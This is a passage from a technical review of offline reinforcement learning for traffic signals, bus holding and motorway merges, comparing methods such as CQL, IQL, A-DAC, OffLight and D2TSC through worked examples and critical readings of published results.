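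To find V, the program minimises the squared error between V and the recorded actions' Q, weighted by τ for actions whose Q is above V and by 1 − τ for those below. (This τ is unrelated to BCQ's threshold.) When τ is 0.5, V is the ordinary average, −28.8 in the example. As τ approaches 1, V approaches −24, the value of the best recorded action.

*Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (Su, Deng and Sun, 2026) sets τ to 0.7, which would put V at −27.8 here. The program then clones the record again, but weights each recorded action by exp(Q − V). The 30-second green gets a weight of about 44 and the 20-second green about 0.11. Although the record contains four times as many 20-second greens as 30-second greens, the new policy chooses 30 seconds 99% of the time. A related method, Sparse Q-Learning, gives no weight to recorded actions whose Q is far enough below V.

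Su and colleagues print a formula for IQL that applies the uneven weights to Q instead of V. A program that followed it literally would favour good actions but also lucky outcomes, such as an interval in which few vehicles happened to arrive.

| Method | 20 seconds (80 records) | 30 seconds (20 records) | 40 seconds (no records) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning, estimated Q | −30 | −24 | −18 | 40 seconds |
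| Cloning, probability | 80% | 20% | 0% | 20 seconds |
| CQL with α = 1, estimated Q | −29.2 | −27.3 | Far lower | 30 seconds |
| CQL with α = 5, estimated Q | −28.7 | −29.1 | Far lower | 20 seconds |
| IQL, probability | 1% | 99% | 0% | 30 seconds |

### Practising in a learned model, or predicting actions from a target

A program can also build a model of the traffic from the recorded data and train on that model. Kunjir and Chawla describe two methods that do this, MOPO and MOReL. Both train several models to predict the next state and treat differences among the predictions as a sign of uncertainty. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward where the predictions differ, and MOReL restricts moves into states where they differ by more than a threshold. This works only if the predictions differ where they are wrong. In the example, the models might all extend the same straight line and predict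 a delay of 18 seconds for the 40-second green. The penalty would then be small, and the program would still choose the 40-second green.

A Decision Transformer does without a value function. It uses the type of neural network behind large language models to predict the next action from recent states, recent actions and the return-to-go, which is the total reward still to come. Su, Sun and Deng (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Decision Transformer for Multi-Agent Traffic Coordination*, give the training objective, which is the same as for cloning except that the network also receives these extra inputs:

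loss = average of [ −log π(aₜ | return-to-go, recent states and actions) ]

In operation, an engineer sets a target and the controller subtracts each reward it receives from that target. In the example, the network would reproduce the 30-second greens for a target of −24, but it has no examples to follow for a target of −18.

These models also have difficulty with stitching, or joining the good part of one recorded sequence to the good part of another. *DRDT3* (2025) lists variants that try to improve stitching, including one that brings back a value function. Luck is probably a bigger problem in traffic. Su and colleagues found that some runs in their emergency-vehicle data earned a high return because of favourable demand, not the signals' actions. A network that learns from such runs may copy actions that had little to do with the result.

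### What a fixed cycle can teach

Kunjir and Chawla believed theirs was the first use of offline reinforcement learning for traffic signals. They studied a roundabout with 10 signals and 68 loop detectors. The state is the vehicle count from each detector, and the action is to run one of 11 phases for ten seconds. The reward is the number of vehicles that leave the roundabout during those ten seconds. They generated the recorded data in the SUMO simulator, using the planning authorities' hourly trip figures for a typical weekday and running the signals in a fixed cycle. They logged a day of operation, about 10,000 steps, and a week, about 70,000.

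A log of timing plans from a fixed cycle would contain only one action. The roundabout study avoids this by treating each ten-second phase as a separate action. The cycle goes through all 11 phases whatever the traffic, so similar counts occur with different phases, almost as if the phases were chosen at random. But the cycle never runs the same phase twice in a row, so a policy that holds a green for 30 seconds has to extrapolate from shorter greens.

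The method, A-DAC, builds a model of the roundabout directly from the record. To estimate the reward for an action in some state, it finds the k most similar recorded states in which the controller took the same action, usually five, and computes

R(s, a) = average of [ rᵢ − r_max · dᵢ ]

Here rᵢ is the reward in a neighbouring record, r_max is the largest of these rewards and dᵢ is the distance to that record, scaled so that distances across the dataset run from 0 to about 1. A high reward from a distant record therefore brings a large penalty. The program then solves the resulting finite model exactly instead of fitting a neural network to targets that change during training.

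Kunjir and Chawla illustrate the penalty with a two-road junction. When two vehicles arrive from north–south and three from east–west, two vehicles get through under either green in the recorded data. Averaging over three neighbours raises the north–south figure to 2.67, because one neighbour has six north–south vehicles, four of which got through. The penalty makes the figures for the two greens almost equal again. In another small test, with three times as much traffic on one road as on the other, the alternating cycle moved three vehicles per step and the learned policy moved four, the maximum possible.

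On the roundabout, BCQ, TD3+BC, MOPO and MOReL all failed to improve on the fixed cycle, even though Kunjir and Chawla tuned each method's pessimism and reported its best setting. An agency with only recorded data could not choose settings this way. BCQ filtered nothing out because all the phases were equally common and passed its threshold. A-DAC improved on the cycle substantially. With the week of data, it matched a policy trained by trial and error in SUMO for about 100,000 steps, and it took 113 minutes instead of 660.

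More data did not reliably improve A-DAC's score, a discounted count of vehicles leaving per hour. When A-DAC used the raw detector counts, its score fell from 495 after one day of data to 487 after a week. When it used features from a trained BCQ network instead, the same increase in data raised its score from 473 to 507.

The methods ranked differently when Kunjir and Chawla trained them on data from a half-trained reinforcement learning policy with added noise. TD3+BC gave the largest improvement, while MOPO and MOReL did worse than the policy that had produced the data. TD3+BC's cloning term probably helps when many recorded actions are good and does little when they follow a cycle that ignores traffic.

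A real junction could supply A-DAC's inputs more easily than those of most signal studies, since loops can count vehicles on the approaches and at the exits. The reward counts departures, which hardly distinguishes a good policy from a mediocre one in light traffic, because almost every vehicle gets through soon under any reasonable timing. Kunjir and Chawla left queue length for later work. A later version of the study, *Optimizing Traffic Control with Model-Based Learning* (Kunjir, Chawla and colleagues, 2023), added a test on a large network of junctions.

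### Richer states and mixed records

*DataLight* (2023) kept an established algorithm, CQL, and changed the description of the traffic. Its state and reward use vehicle speeds and the spread of traffic along the road. This gives the controller more information than a queue count, because ten vehicles approaching at 50 km/h need a different response from ten that are crawling. The records came from the CityFlow simulator, which provides every vehicle's speed and position. A real junction would need radar, cameras or data from the vehicles, since a loop detector can measure speed only at one spot.

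The most relevant test for a city with old equipment is the one on fixed-time data. *DataLight* reports identical results for BCQ and CQL on this test, probably because of a copying error, so they can't show which of the two learns better from such data. *Goal-Conditioned Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also used a fixed-time controller to generate data, on the Jinan and Hangzhou networks in CityFlow. It supplements small datasets with artificial records. These may help a neural network learn smoothly, but they contain no new observations of how traffic responds to untried signal timings.

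OffLight, by Bokade and Jin, is designed for their simulated mixture of records from different controllers, including a greedy rule and MAPPO, a policy trained by trial and error in the simulator. Such a log doesn't record which controller was in charge at each moment, so OffLight has to infer it. A graph autoencoder compresses recent observations and actions at neighbouring junctions into a short code, and the codes form a separate cluster for each controller. A decoder then estimates from the code how likely the old controller was to choose each phase.

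OffLight uses this estimate to weight each record. At every junction, it divides the probability of the recorded phase under the new policy by the estimated probability under the old one. If the new policy would choose the phase 80% of the time and the old controller chose it 20% of the time, the ratio is 4. OffLight averages the ratios over the junctions, so records of actions that the new policy favours count for more. It multiplies the result by a second weight, which rises with the total reward of the six-minute episode. Luck can again affect this second weight, since an episode can earn a high reward simply because few vehicles arrived.

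Bokade and Jin prove that importance weights of this kind give unbiased estimates if the model of the old controllers is exact. But the proof uses the product of the ratios over all junctions and all steps, whereas OffLight averages them over the junctions at one step. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover OffLight's weights.

The weights work with either CQL or TD3+BC. The table gives average travel times in seconds at medium demand, the level that Bokade and Jin took from real data. The Manhattan data are traffic patterns derived from taxi trips, according to *A Parallel Hybrid Action Space Reinforcement Learning Model* (2025).

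| Controller | Jinan | Hangzhou | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 380 | 393 | 574 |
| Greedy rule | 310 | 307 | 527 |
| MAPPO (simulator-trained) | 283 | 281 | 368 |
| Cloning | 388 | 393 | 595 |
| CQL | 338 | 350 | 524 |
| TD3+BC | 357 | 339 | 495 |
| OffLight with CQL | 307 | 305 | 456 |
| OffLight with TD3+BC | 317 | 300 | 423 |

Bokade and Jin report that OffLight cuts travel time by up to 7.8% and queue length by up to 11.2% compared with other offline methods. Their detailed results don't match the travel-time figure. Across the three networks and three levels of demand, OffLight's travel times are 7% to 19% shorter than those of the same algorithm without the weights. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but OffLight's travel times are shorter in all 18 comparisons.

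OffLight compares less well with the controllers that generated its training data. It had longer travel times than MAPPO, one of those controllers, in every case. In Jinan at low demand, the greedy rule also had shorter travel times than both versions of OffLight. The greedy rule had shorter queues than both versions in seven of the nine combinations of network and demand, even though OffLight's reward is the negative of the queue length. An engineer who knew which records came from the best controller might have done better by cloning that controller's decisions.

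OffLight's state consists of the current signal phase and, for each lane, the number of vehicles, their average speed and the number halted. Bokade and Jin say loops or cameras could realistically provide this data. A camera could do so within its range, but a loop at the stop line could not count the halted vehicles. Li and colleagues had the same gap in Zhuzhou and had to fill it by inference.

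### Sequence models in 2026

More recent work on signals includes several Decision Transformers, although this kind of model failed in *DataLight*'s experiments. Su, Sun and Deng built one called MADT for networks of junctions, with an added component that lets each junction take account of its neighbours. They simulated 1,000 hours in CityFlow under MaxPressure, a rule that favours the phase with the largest difference between the queues before and after the junction. This gave about 720,000 decision steps for each network. The state includes queue lengths and waiting times in every lane, which few junctions can measure.

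On a grid of nine junctions, the average travel time was 328.5 seconds with MADT and 385.6 with MaxPressure, a reduction of 14.8%. MaxPressure was the only controller in MADT's training record, so improving on it this much offline would be an important result, but the source of the improvement is unclear. When Su and colleagues removed the return-to-go, the remaining network only predicted what MaxPressure would do next, yet it still achieved 345.6 seconds. An accurate copy should take about as long as MaxPressure. The copy may have been faster because it changes phase less often, since MaxPressure can change every five seconds and spends three of those seconds on yellow each time.

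MaxPressure is also an inconsistent baseline. It clearly beat fixed timing in the MADT study but did worse than fixed timing in all nine of Bokade and Jin's comparisons. The MADT study's baselines do not include CQL, IQL or any other offline method with a value function.

The controller in the emergency-vehicle study clears a path for an ambulance or fire engine through a grid of 16 junctions. It was trained on 5,000 simulated runs, 70% from an expert policy, 15% from a noisy one and 15% from random choices. The emergency vehicle's average travel time was 142.3 seconds with conventional fixed-timing preemption, 102.1 with CQL, 99.4 with IQL and 88.6 with the Decision Transformer. With plain cloning, the trip took 124.7 seconds in a preliminary test.

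In the same study, a dispatcher could change the emergency vehicle's priority over other traffic by changing the target return, without retraining the controller. With a target return of 100, the vehicle took 72.4 seconds and other drivers lost an average of 16.8 seconds each. With a target of −400, the vehicle took 138.2 seconds and other drivers lost an average of 5.4 seconds. The simulator, LightSim, treats traffic as a flow between cells 75 metres long and leaves out drivers' reactions to a siren, which probably matter a great deal when an ambulance is in a queue.

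### What pessimism costs

In the example with three green times, the old controller's average delay was 28.8 seconds. If a rule let the new policy use each green at most ten percentage points more or less often than before, the policy could raise the share of 30-second greens from 20% to 30%, which would cut the delay to 28.2 seconds. BCQ with a low threshold limits which greens the policy may use but not how often, and it cuts the delay to 24 seconds. A method that restricts only the list of actions can therefore reduce delay more using the same recorded data.

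Because the cautious methods rule out untried timings to avoid a disastrous choice, none of them can get below 24 in the example, even if an untried green of 35 seconds would be better. If the old controller had always given 20 seconds, they would all recommend 20 seconds.

The traffic studies show this drawback in different ways. At the simulated roundabout, four pessimistic methods could not improve on a fixed cycle that ignores traffic. In the emergency-vehicle study, CQL's policy made the vehicle stop 2.1 times on average, against 1.2 for the Decision Transformer, and Su and colleagues suggest that CQL was too cautious at congested junctions. MADT's travel time rose from 328.5 seconds with MaxPressure data to 352.1 when half of the data was random and 398.7 when all of it was. Random data covers far more actions than MaxPressure data, so coverage alone was not enough. The data also has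 to include good decisions in the kind of traffic that good decisions produce.

Weighting the records can recover part of the loss. In OffLight's tests, 33%, 50% or 67% of the data came from an expert and the rest was random. Every method did worse as the expert's share fell, but OffLight declined more slowly than CQL or TD3+BC. Weighting by the ratio of new to old probabilities contributed more than favoring high-reward episodes, cutting travel time by up to 10% compared with 4% to 6%.

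This probably makes a record from several reasonable controllers more useful to a city than a much longer one from a single timetable. A cautious algorithm can then learn which of the recorded actions worked best in each traffic condition. If the record contains only poor control, the algorithm has to depart from it to achieve much, and there is little in the record to show when a departure will go wrong.

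### Offline training followed by online tuning

One way to reduce this problem is to start with a policy trained offline and let it keep learning by trial and error. The policy performs reasonably from the start, and new observations can correct its value estimates for actions missing from the record.

Switching from offline to online learning can go badly at first, because pessimistic values are not comparable with newly observed ones. Suppose the junction in the example also allowed a 25-second green with a true delay of 27 seconds. CQL values the 30-second green at −27.3, although its true value is −24. After a few trials of the 25-second green, the program would value it at −27 and choose it over the 30-second green until new observations corrected the older value. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) groups the existing remedies into balancing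 exploration, calibrating the values beforehand and keeping the old records in the training data. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds a separate value function and trains it on a first batch of online data before the policy starts to change.

Some evidence from road junctions supports the head start, but it concerns automated vehicles. *Digital Twin-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (2025) combined CQL with cloning to train driving policies on InD, a dataset of real vehicle trajectories, and then tuned them online. In a related study, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (2025), pretrained policies started with a much higher reward than untrained ones and reached a high success rate in far fewer episodes.

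*Traffic Signal Control Using Lightweight Transformers* (2023) presents DTLight, a Decision Transformer that trains on a fixed record and then continues training online in CityFlow. *SIGMA* (2026) also pretrains before going online, by copying reference choices among eight phases. Its offline samples do not form continuous sequences, so the state that followed an action is often unknown. SIGMA fills in the missing state from the most similar samples with the same action, much as A-DAC uses rewards from neighbouring records.

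Tuning in a simulator means the final controller is trained partly on simulated traffic, including any errors in the simulation. Tuning on the street avoids those errors, but the agency then has to decide how much worse a trial timing may be than the present one. Traffic may also have changed since the record ended. *Residual Learning and Context Encoding for Adaptive Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that earlier tuning methods assume the environment still matches the offline data. After a road closure or the start of a school term, a controller would have to correct its old value estimates and learn the new traffic at the same time.

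## Can rewards and actions missing from the record be reconstructed?

Offline algorithms need a state, an action and a reward in every record, and traffic logs often lack one of them. If a sensor fails for an hour, a program can estimate the missing readings from earlier data or from neighbouring junctions. *DiffLight* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents an offline signal controller that uses a single model to fill such gaps and choose signals.

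It is harder to fill in a quantity that nobody has recorded, such as the delay at most junctions or the effect of holds on a route where no bus was held. A program has no examples of these to learn from, so it has to derive them another way, such as from a theory of how queues form. The results so far are promising, but they all come from simulators in which the theory fits the traffic fairly well.

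### How a queue grows and clears

Li and colleagues needed to know the delay at their junction in Zhuzhou, where the cameras provide only short-range vehicle counts and five-minute flows. Their method, D2TSC, starts from a standard model of a queue in one lane. It assumes that vehicles arrive at a constant rate and that none leave while the light is red. When the light turns green, the queue discharges at a higher constant rate until it is gone, and later arrivals drive through without stopping.

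Suppose the light is red for 60 seconds, 0.2 vehicles arrive per second and 0.5 per second can leave on green. At the end of red, 12 vehicles are waiting. The queue then shrinks by 0.3 vehicles a second and clears 40 seconds into the green. The number of waiting vehicles rises steadily from 0 to 12 and falls back to 0 over 100 seconds, so the total delay is the area of a triangle:

½ × 100 × 12 = 600 vehicle-seconds

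Twenty vehicles arrive during those 100 seconds, so they lose an average of 30 seconds each.

The camera covers only 150 metres of the lane, so the program also has to work out where the vehicles stand. For this, D2TSC uses shockwave theory, which treats the boundary between moving and stationary traffic as a wave. One wave travels upstream from the stop line as vehicles join the back of the queue. Another follows when the light turns green, because each driver starts a moment after the one in front. The queue is longest when the starting wave catches up with the back of the queue:

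q_max = w₂ · (q₀ + w₁ · T) / (w₂ − w₁)

Here T is the red time, q₀ is the length of any queue left over from the previous cycle, and w₁ and w₂ are the speeds of the stopping and starting waves. Li and colleagues assume that the starting wave travels 150 metres in 25 seconds, or 6 metres per second. In the example, w₁ is then about 1.76 metres per second, and the queue reaches 150 metres, or 20 vehicles at 7.5 metres each, which only just fits within the camera's range. Multiplying half the red time by 20 vehicles again gives 600 vehicle-seconds.

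### Estimating the part of the queue that the camera misses

When the light turns green after 120 seconds of red, 24 vehicles are waiting, but the camera can count only 20. The queue takes 80 seconds to clear, and the total delay is 2,400 vehicle-seconds. A program that treated the camera count as the queue length would calculate about 2,060 vehicle-seconds, which is 14% too low.

The count still gives some indication of how many vehicles are hidden. By 25 seconds into the green, it has fallen to seven or eight, although 16 or 17 vehicles have yet to get through. It then stays level for 30 seconds because vehicles from beyond the camera's range replace those that leave. A longer hidden queue would keep the count level for longer.

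D2TSC uses this pattern to infer the full queue. For any arrival rate, discharge rate and starting count, it can calculate the count the camera should report at each moment. This is the smaller of two numbers: the count if the whole queue were in range, and the largest number of vehicles that could be in range, given how many have left and when. It then looks for the three values that best reproduce the actual counts in that lane and cycle.

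Li and colleagues compare the calculated and actual counts using a Gaussian process, which treats each actual count as the calculated value plus a normally distributed error and allows errors close together in time to be similar. With their settings, the error has a standard deviation of about 1.2 vehicles. If time is in seconds, errors five seconds apart are almost unrelated, so this step is close to an ordinary least-squares fit.

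The calculated curve has sharp corners, so the usual methods, which follow its slope to the best fit, don't work. The program instead tries 1,000 random sets of values with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It always accepts a set that makes the observed counts more likely than the current set does. If a new set makes them half as likely, the program accepts it half the time. It discards the first three-quarters of the accepted sets and averages the rest.

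The five-minute flow usually covers several signal cycles. Li and colleagues divide it among them by assuming that the arrival rate in each cycle is proportional to the highest camera count in that cycle. A cycle with a peak of 15 vehicles gets 1.5 times the arrival rate of one with a peak of 10. This works less well when the queue extends beyond the camera's range. If the camera can see only 20 vehicles, queues of 20 and 30 both produce a peak of 20.

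The last step combines the delays in all the lanes into a reward for each five-minute interval. Li and colleagues describe this reward as the average delay per vehicle, but their printed formula multiplies each lane's total delay by its flow before averaging. Suppose one lane has 20 vehicles and 600 vehicle-seconds of delay, and another has 10 vehicles and 300 vehicle-seconds. The average delay is 30 seconds per vehicle in both lanes, but the formula gives 500. A program that used the formula as printed would give busy lanes more weight than they should have in an average delay per vehicle.

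### From inferred delays to signal timings

With a reward in every record, D2TSC can learn cycle lengths and green shares by Sparse Q-Learning, the relative of IQL. Each recorded timing gets the weight

max(0, 1 + (Q − V) / 2α)

where V is the typical value in that state. Li and colleagues set α to 0.01 because larger values made the policy too cautious. With rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the program ignores any timing whose estimated value is more than 0.02 below V. The policy therefore imitates a strict selection from the log.

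Two additions help the program learn from so few records. The order of the phases in Zhuzhou changes during the day, so the same lane may get its green in different phases. D2TSC adds up the flows of all the lanes that share each phase and gives the network that total as the phase's demand. It also adds a little random noise to the recorded traffic during training, so that similar traffic gets similar values.

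Li and colleagues checked the inferred delays in SUMO, where they knew the position and speed of every vehicle. The estimates followed the true delays closely, including at peak times when queues extended beyond the camera's range. They then trained D2TSC and several other methods on the inferred rewards and compared the resulting controllers by their true delays and queues. The table gives totals for the junction, averaged over the seven days of demand from June 2023.

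| Controller | Delay | Queue length |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 6,256 | 6,323 |
| Adaptive system in use | 4,612 | 3,679 |
| Cloning | 4,659 | 3,658 |
| TD3+BC | 4,603 | 3,627 |
| *DataLight*'s method (CQL) | 4,582 | 3,614 |
| IQL | 4,581 | 3,610 |
| D2TSC | 4,526 | 3,509 |
| Cloning, then online algorithm on fixed data | 8,408 | 6,795 |

D2TSC's delay was 28% lower than the fixed plan's, but only 1.9% lower than that of the adaptive system already running at the junction. D2TSC beat the adaptive system on all seven days, and Li and colleagues describe that system as close to expert level, which makes the small gain more respectable. Training without any protection against extrapolation can make a controller worse. The controller in the last row of the table started as a copy of the recorded one, and further training on the same fixed data raised its delay by about 80%.

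The 1.9% margin is hard to rely on, because the training data came from the same simulation as the test. Li and colleagues also report results for the best models from training, which tends to make a method look better than it is when the margin is this small.

Some of the detailed results are also odd. Cloning had a delay of 4,131 on 21 June, far below any other controller on any day, although it only imitates the log. For D2TSC without the step that adds up flows by phase, the printed average is 4,659, but the seven daily figures average 4,576. Based on the daily figures, the step improves D2TSC's average by about 1%, not the 3% implied by the printed average.

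The inferred rewards probably deserve more confidence than the ranking of the controllers. All four offline methods that guard against extrapolation did better than cloning, which uses no rewards, so the inferred delays must have carried some useful information. But the test was favourable, because SUMO's default car takes up 7.5 metres in a queue, exactly what D2TSC assumes, while a real queue contains lorries and buses.

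Li and colleagues published a journal version in *Data Science for Transportation* in December 2025. In the abstract, they describe the same kind of evaluation in a customised simulation and mention no field test.

### Treating a late bus as a held bus

In the Chengdu bus study, Shen and colleagues reward even spacing between buses, which can be calculated from GPS positions alone, and subtract a small penalty for holding. The action is missing because every recorded hold is zero, so the program uses chance delays in place of holds.

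Suppose the drive to the next stop normally takes 120 seconds. A bus that waits 30 seconds before driving arrives 150 seconds after it was ready to leave. A bus that leaves immediately but loses 30 seconds at a red light also arrives after 150 seconds. In both cases, the bus ahead has pulled further away, the bus behind has come closer, and the same number of passengers have gathered at the next stop. The program can therefore label the second trip as a 30-second hold.

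For a bus that takes longer than average, the label is

hold = W / (η · σ) × (travel time − average travel time)

W is the longest hold the operator allows, σ is the standard deviation of travel time on that stretch of road, and η is a setting. The program cuts off any label above W. A bus that is early or on time gets a label of zero, because holding a bus cannot make it arrive sooner.

The reconstructed holding time depends heavily on the setting η. If W is 60 seconds and σ is 30, a 30-second delay correctly becomes a 30-second hold when η is 2, but a 60-second hold when η is 1. When η is 0.1, every bus at least 3 seconds late is counted as held for the full 60 seconds. Shen and colleagues tried values of η from 0.1 to 1.5.

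A single η also can't be right for every stretch of road. With W at 60 and η at 2, a delay of one standard deviation is always labeled as a 30-second hold. That is twice the true delay on a road where the standard deviation is 15 seconds, and half the true delay where it is 60 seconds.

Traffic delays happen to buses with all kinds of gaps around them, so the relabelled log contains both short and long holds in similar situations. Perhaps for this reason, Shen and colleagues use an ordinary learning algorithm with no penalty for untried actions. One network sets the hold based on the stop and the gaps to the buses ahead and behind, and another estimates that hold's value.

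The buses reach their stops at different times, and holding one changes the gaps around the others. A third network estimates how the other buses' departures during a bus's trip to the next stop contribute to the reward. It is a graph neural network, which combines information from connected points, in this case those departures. All the buses share one policy. Separate policies gave worse results, even with five times as much data.

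### How far a labelled hold can be from a real one

Shen and colleagues measure the error in the labels with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the outcomes in one distribution would have to move to match another. If every bus in one set arrives 10 seconds later than its counterpart in the other, the distance between the two sets of arrival times is 10 seconds.

Even perfectly scaled labels misrepresent when buses arrive with and without a hold. In the example with η at 2, every trip labelled as a 30-second hold took exactly 150 seconds, because the program calculated the label from the travel time. A bus that the operator really held for 30 seconds would still face random traffic afterwards. If travel times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, its arrival would differ from the labelled one by about 24 seconds on average. Trips labelled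 as having no hold include only buses that were early or on time, so they arrive on average about 24 seconds sooner than buses without a hold really do.

The general result is an upper limit on the distance between the next state after a real hold and the next state in the relabelled log:

distance ≤ constant × L × ( |W/η − σ| + σ )

The first term in the brackets is the scaling error, which is zero when η equals W/σ. The second is the random variation in travel time, which no choice of η can remove. L is the Lipschitz constant, the most that the next state can change per second of difference in arrival time.

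Travel time therefore has to vary enough to produce a useful range of labels, but more variation also makes the labels less accurate.

The proof assumes that travel times in the log and in later operation are independent and have the same distribution. It also assumes that what happens after a bus arrives depends on when it arrives and not on why it was late. L must also be finite. Shen and colleagues say this generally holds because L can be as large as necessary, but a large L makes the limit too loose to be of much use.

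Shen and colleagues also present the result as valid for every length of hold, but the proof averages over all the delays in the log. If η is badly chosen, the error for a long hold can be well above that average. The result concerns only the training data, so it does not bound how badly the learned policy might perform.

### What the bus controller achieved

The test route is a loop around Chengdu's First Ring Road. Shen and colleagues measured how much the headway, the time between consecutive buses at a stop, varied during the morning peak. They compared their controller with a version that learns by trial and error and with a simple rule that holds a bus in proportion to how closely it follows the one ahead.

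At first, the trial-and-error version made the service worse than no control, and passengers would have had about 40 mornings of irregular buses while it learned. The offline version worked well from the first morning. After training, the two performed about equally, with a lowest standard deviation of the headway of 103 seconds for the trial-and-error version and 104 for the offline version, compared with 114 for the simple rule. At a standard deviation of 120 seconds, the offline controller needed about 25% less holding than the rule.

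Shen and colleagues also trained the offline method on a log in which the simple rule had held the buses. The resulting controller did worse than the rule itself, even though the holds in this log were real rather than invented. The rule always responds to the same headway with the same hold, so its log doesn't show what other holds would do at that headway. Logs from any controller that follows fixed rules have this gap. Random traffic delays provide the variety that such logs lack.

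The method needs little data, which would be useful on a route where the timetable changes often. With more than five mornings of data, the standard deviation of the headway mostly stayed below 120 seconds. The results also held up when Shen and colleagues let passengers board during a hold and when they changed the number of passengers arriving at each stop.

However, the simulator makes the method's main assumption easy to meet. It draws each travel time at random from a lognormal distribution, so a delay is due to chance and specific to one bus, as the relabelling requires.

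### Choosing settings without a trial

For their main results, Shen and colleagues chose η by running the trained policies in the simulator, which an operator with only a log can't do. They also tested choosing settings from the log alone, by training many policies with different settings and ranking them by the average value each policy's own networks predicted at the end of training.

The predicted values were all too low, but they still ranked the policies informatively, with a rank correlation of 0.67 with the actual results, where 1 is a perfect match. The policies fell into two clear groups, those that had learned something useful and those that had not, and the predicted values separated the groups well.

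| Policy | Standard deviation of headway | Average hold |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all, by actual result | 96 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Ranked 1st by predicted value | 125 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Ranked 2nd | 111 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Ranked 3rd | 117 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Ranked 4th | 98 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Ranked 5th | 113 seconds | 44 seconds |

The fourth policy is almost as good as the best one, while the fifth holds buses for much longer and still has less regular headways. Shen and colleagues suggest running the top few policies on different days and keeping the best, so the final choice would still involve a small experiment with passengers. This is much less risky than learning from scratch on the street. But the method relies on each policy's own value estimates, which can be far too high when training goes wrong.

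### Physics for the stretches that no vehicle can observe

On a motorway with a few automated vehicles, the record may be missing the state itself. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (Liu, Xie and Xiong, 2026) studies a merge where automated vehicles adjust their speed to keep traffic flowing. Each vehicle observes only the traffic around it, but the controller needs the density and average speed on the whole approach, which the study divides into 300-metre cells.

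The main test had 2,500 vehicles an hour on the motorway, and 15% of all vehicles were automated. At the free-flow speed of 30 metres per second, each cell contains about seven vehicles, of which only one on average is automated. Many cells will contain no automated vehicles at a given moment.

Physics helps to fill these gaps because vehicles don't appear or vanish between junctions. If a cell contains nine vehicles, six enter and four leave, it must then contain eleven. The traffic model also limits the flow from one cell to the next:

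flow = smaller of (what the first cell can send, what the next cell can receive)

A cell can send little traffic when it is nearly empty and receive little when it is nearly full. The model also corrects for automated vehicles, which can slow the traffic behind them or smooth its flow.

A neural network estimates the density and speed in every cell from each automated vehicle's last ten observations and actions. Training requires the estimated traffic to reproduce what the automated vehicles observed, and penalizes it for changing from one moment to the next in ways the physical model doesn't predict. Because this is a penalty and not a strict requirement, the estimate can depart from the physical model where the data clearly contradict it.

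Seven further networks learn to predict the next state and the reward, and serve as an artificial motorway for training the policy. The surrounding traffic in this learned model responds to the automated vehicles, unlike vehicles that replay recorded trajectories. To guard against errors, Liu and colleagues combine a penalty like MOPO's with a cut-off like MOReL's and limit each practice run to five steps.

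The method was tested in SUMO on a merge based on a section of the Hujin expressway, using about a million recorded steps from 1,000 simulated runs. The physical model reduced the average error in the predicted traffic state by 77%, from 0.412 to 0.095.

Liu and colleagues also measured how well each version predicted its own reconstructed traffic. The version without physics scored almost as well as the one with it, with an error of 0.019 against 0.016. Its reconstructed traffic was consistent but largely wrong, and researchers could not have detected this from a log without the true densities.

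Control improved much less than the traffic estimate did. The table gives average times in seconds. The version without a learned model uses a multi-vehicle form of IQL and the same physics-based traffic estimates.

| Controller | Travel time | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 145.8 | 85.4 |
| Offline, learned model without physics | 122.9 | 65.4 |
| Offline, physics but no learned model | 120.7 | 57.1 |
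| Offline, learned model with physics | 117.0 | 54.6 |
| Trial and error in SUMO | 107.9 | 47.5 |

Using physics shortened the average trip by about 5%, and training the controller in the learned model shortened it by another 3%. The full method shortened trips about three-quarters as much as learning by trial and error did. In further tests, its advantage over no control was small in light traffic and grew quickly above about 2,000 vehicles an hour. Automating more than about a third of the vehicles brought little further benefit.

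The physical model reconstructs the state, but Liu and colleagues took the reward from the simulator. Their reward depends on the density and speed in every cell, so a real log from automated vehicles would lack the reward too. An operator could calculate a reward from the reconstructed state, but any error in the reconstruction would affect both the controller's input and the reward it is trained on.

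### How the assumptions could fail on a real road

D2TSC assumes that vehicles arrive at a constant rate within each cycle, but near another signal they tend to arrive in groups. In the first queue example, 20 vehicles arrived evenly over 100 seconds and lost 600 vehicle-seconds. If the same 20 had arrived during the 40 seconds of green, at the same rate as they could leave, they would have lost almost nothing. The camera count would then rise during the green, whereas the count in D2TSC's queue model rises during red and afterwards falls or stays level, so none of the curves available to the program would fit.

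Such an error would matter most if it depended on the signal timings. Coordinating neighbouring signals well largely means getting groups of vehicles to arrive on green. If the inferred delay is too high in those cycles, the program will undervalue the timings that produce them. Random errors would do less harm, because they tend to average out over many cycles. Before training on the inferred delays, a city could check for this problem by comparing them with measured travel times for a few weeks.

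The bus method could fail when a delay affects more than one bus. Suppose three buses run 300 seconds apart. If only the middle one loses 60 seconds, the gap behind it shrinks to 240 seconds, as it would after a real hold. If a crash delays the middle bus and the one behind it by 60 seconds each, that gap stays at 300. The program would label both cases as the same hold and so underestimate how much holding a bus changes the gap behind it. Rain, roadworks and rush-hour congestion all cause shared delays, so they are probably common in a real log.

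A direct check is possible here because holding a bus for half a minute is safe and causes little disruption. An operator could hold a small number of buses at random and compare the gaps at the next stop with those after labelled holds. The same trial would help set η for each stretch of road. Shen and colleagues say they are looking for a chance to test the method with the local bus operator.

On the motorway, the traffic model's weak point is its assumption that a congested cell can still send vehicles on at the road's full capacity. Real merges often let fewer vehicles through once a queue has formed, and preventing that loss is a major reason to control them. A reconstruction that relies heavily on the model's formula could overestimate the flow out of a queue and so underestimate the benefit of preventing one. Loop detectors at a few points would show whether the estimated densities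 are right. Liu and colleagues leave tests with field data, and with a traffic model that doesn't match the road, to later work.

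## How can a policy be judged before it controls anything?

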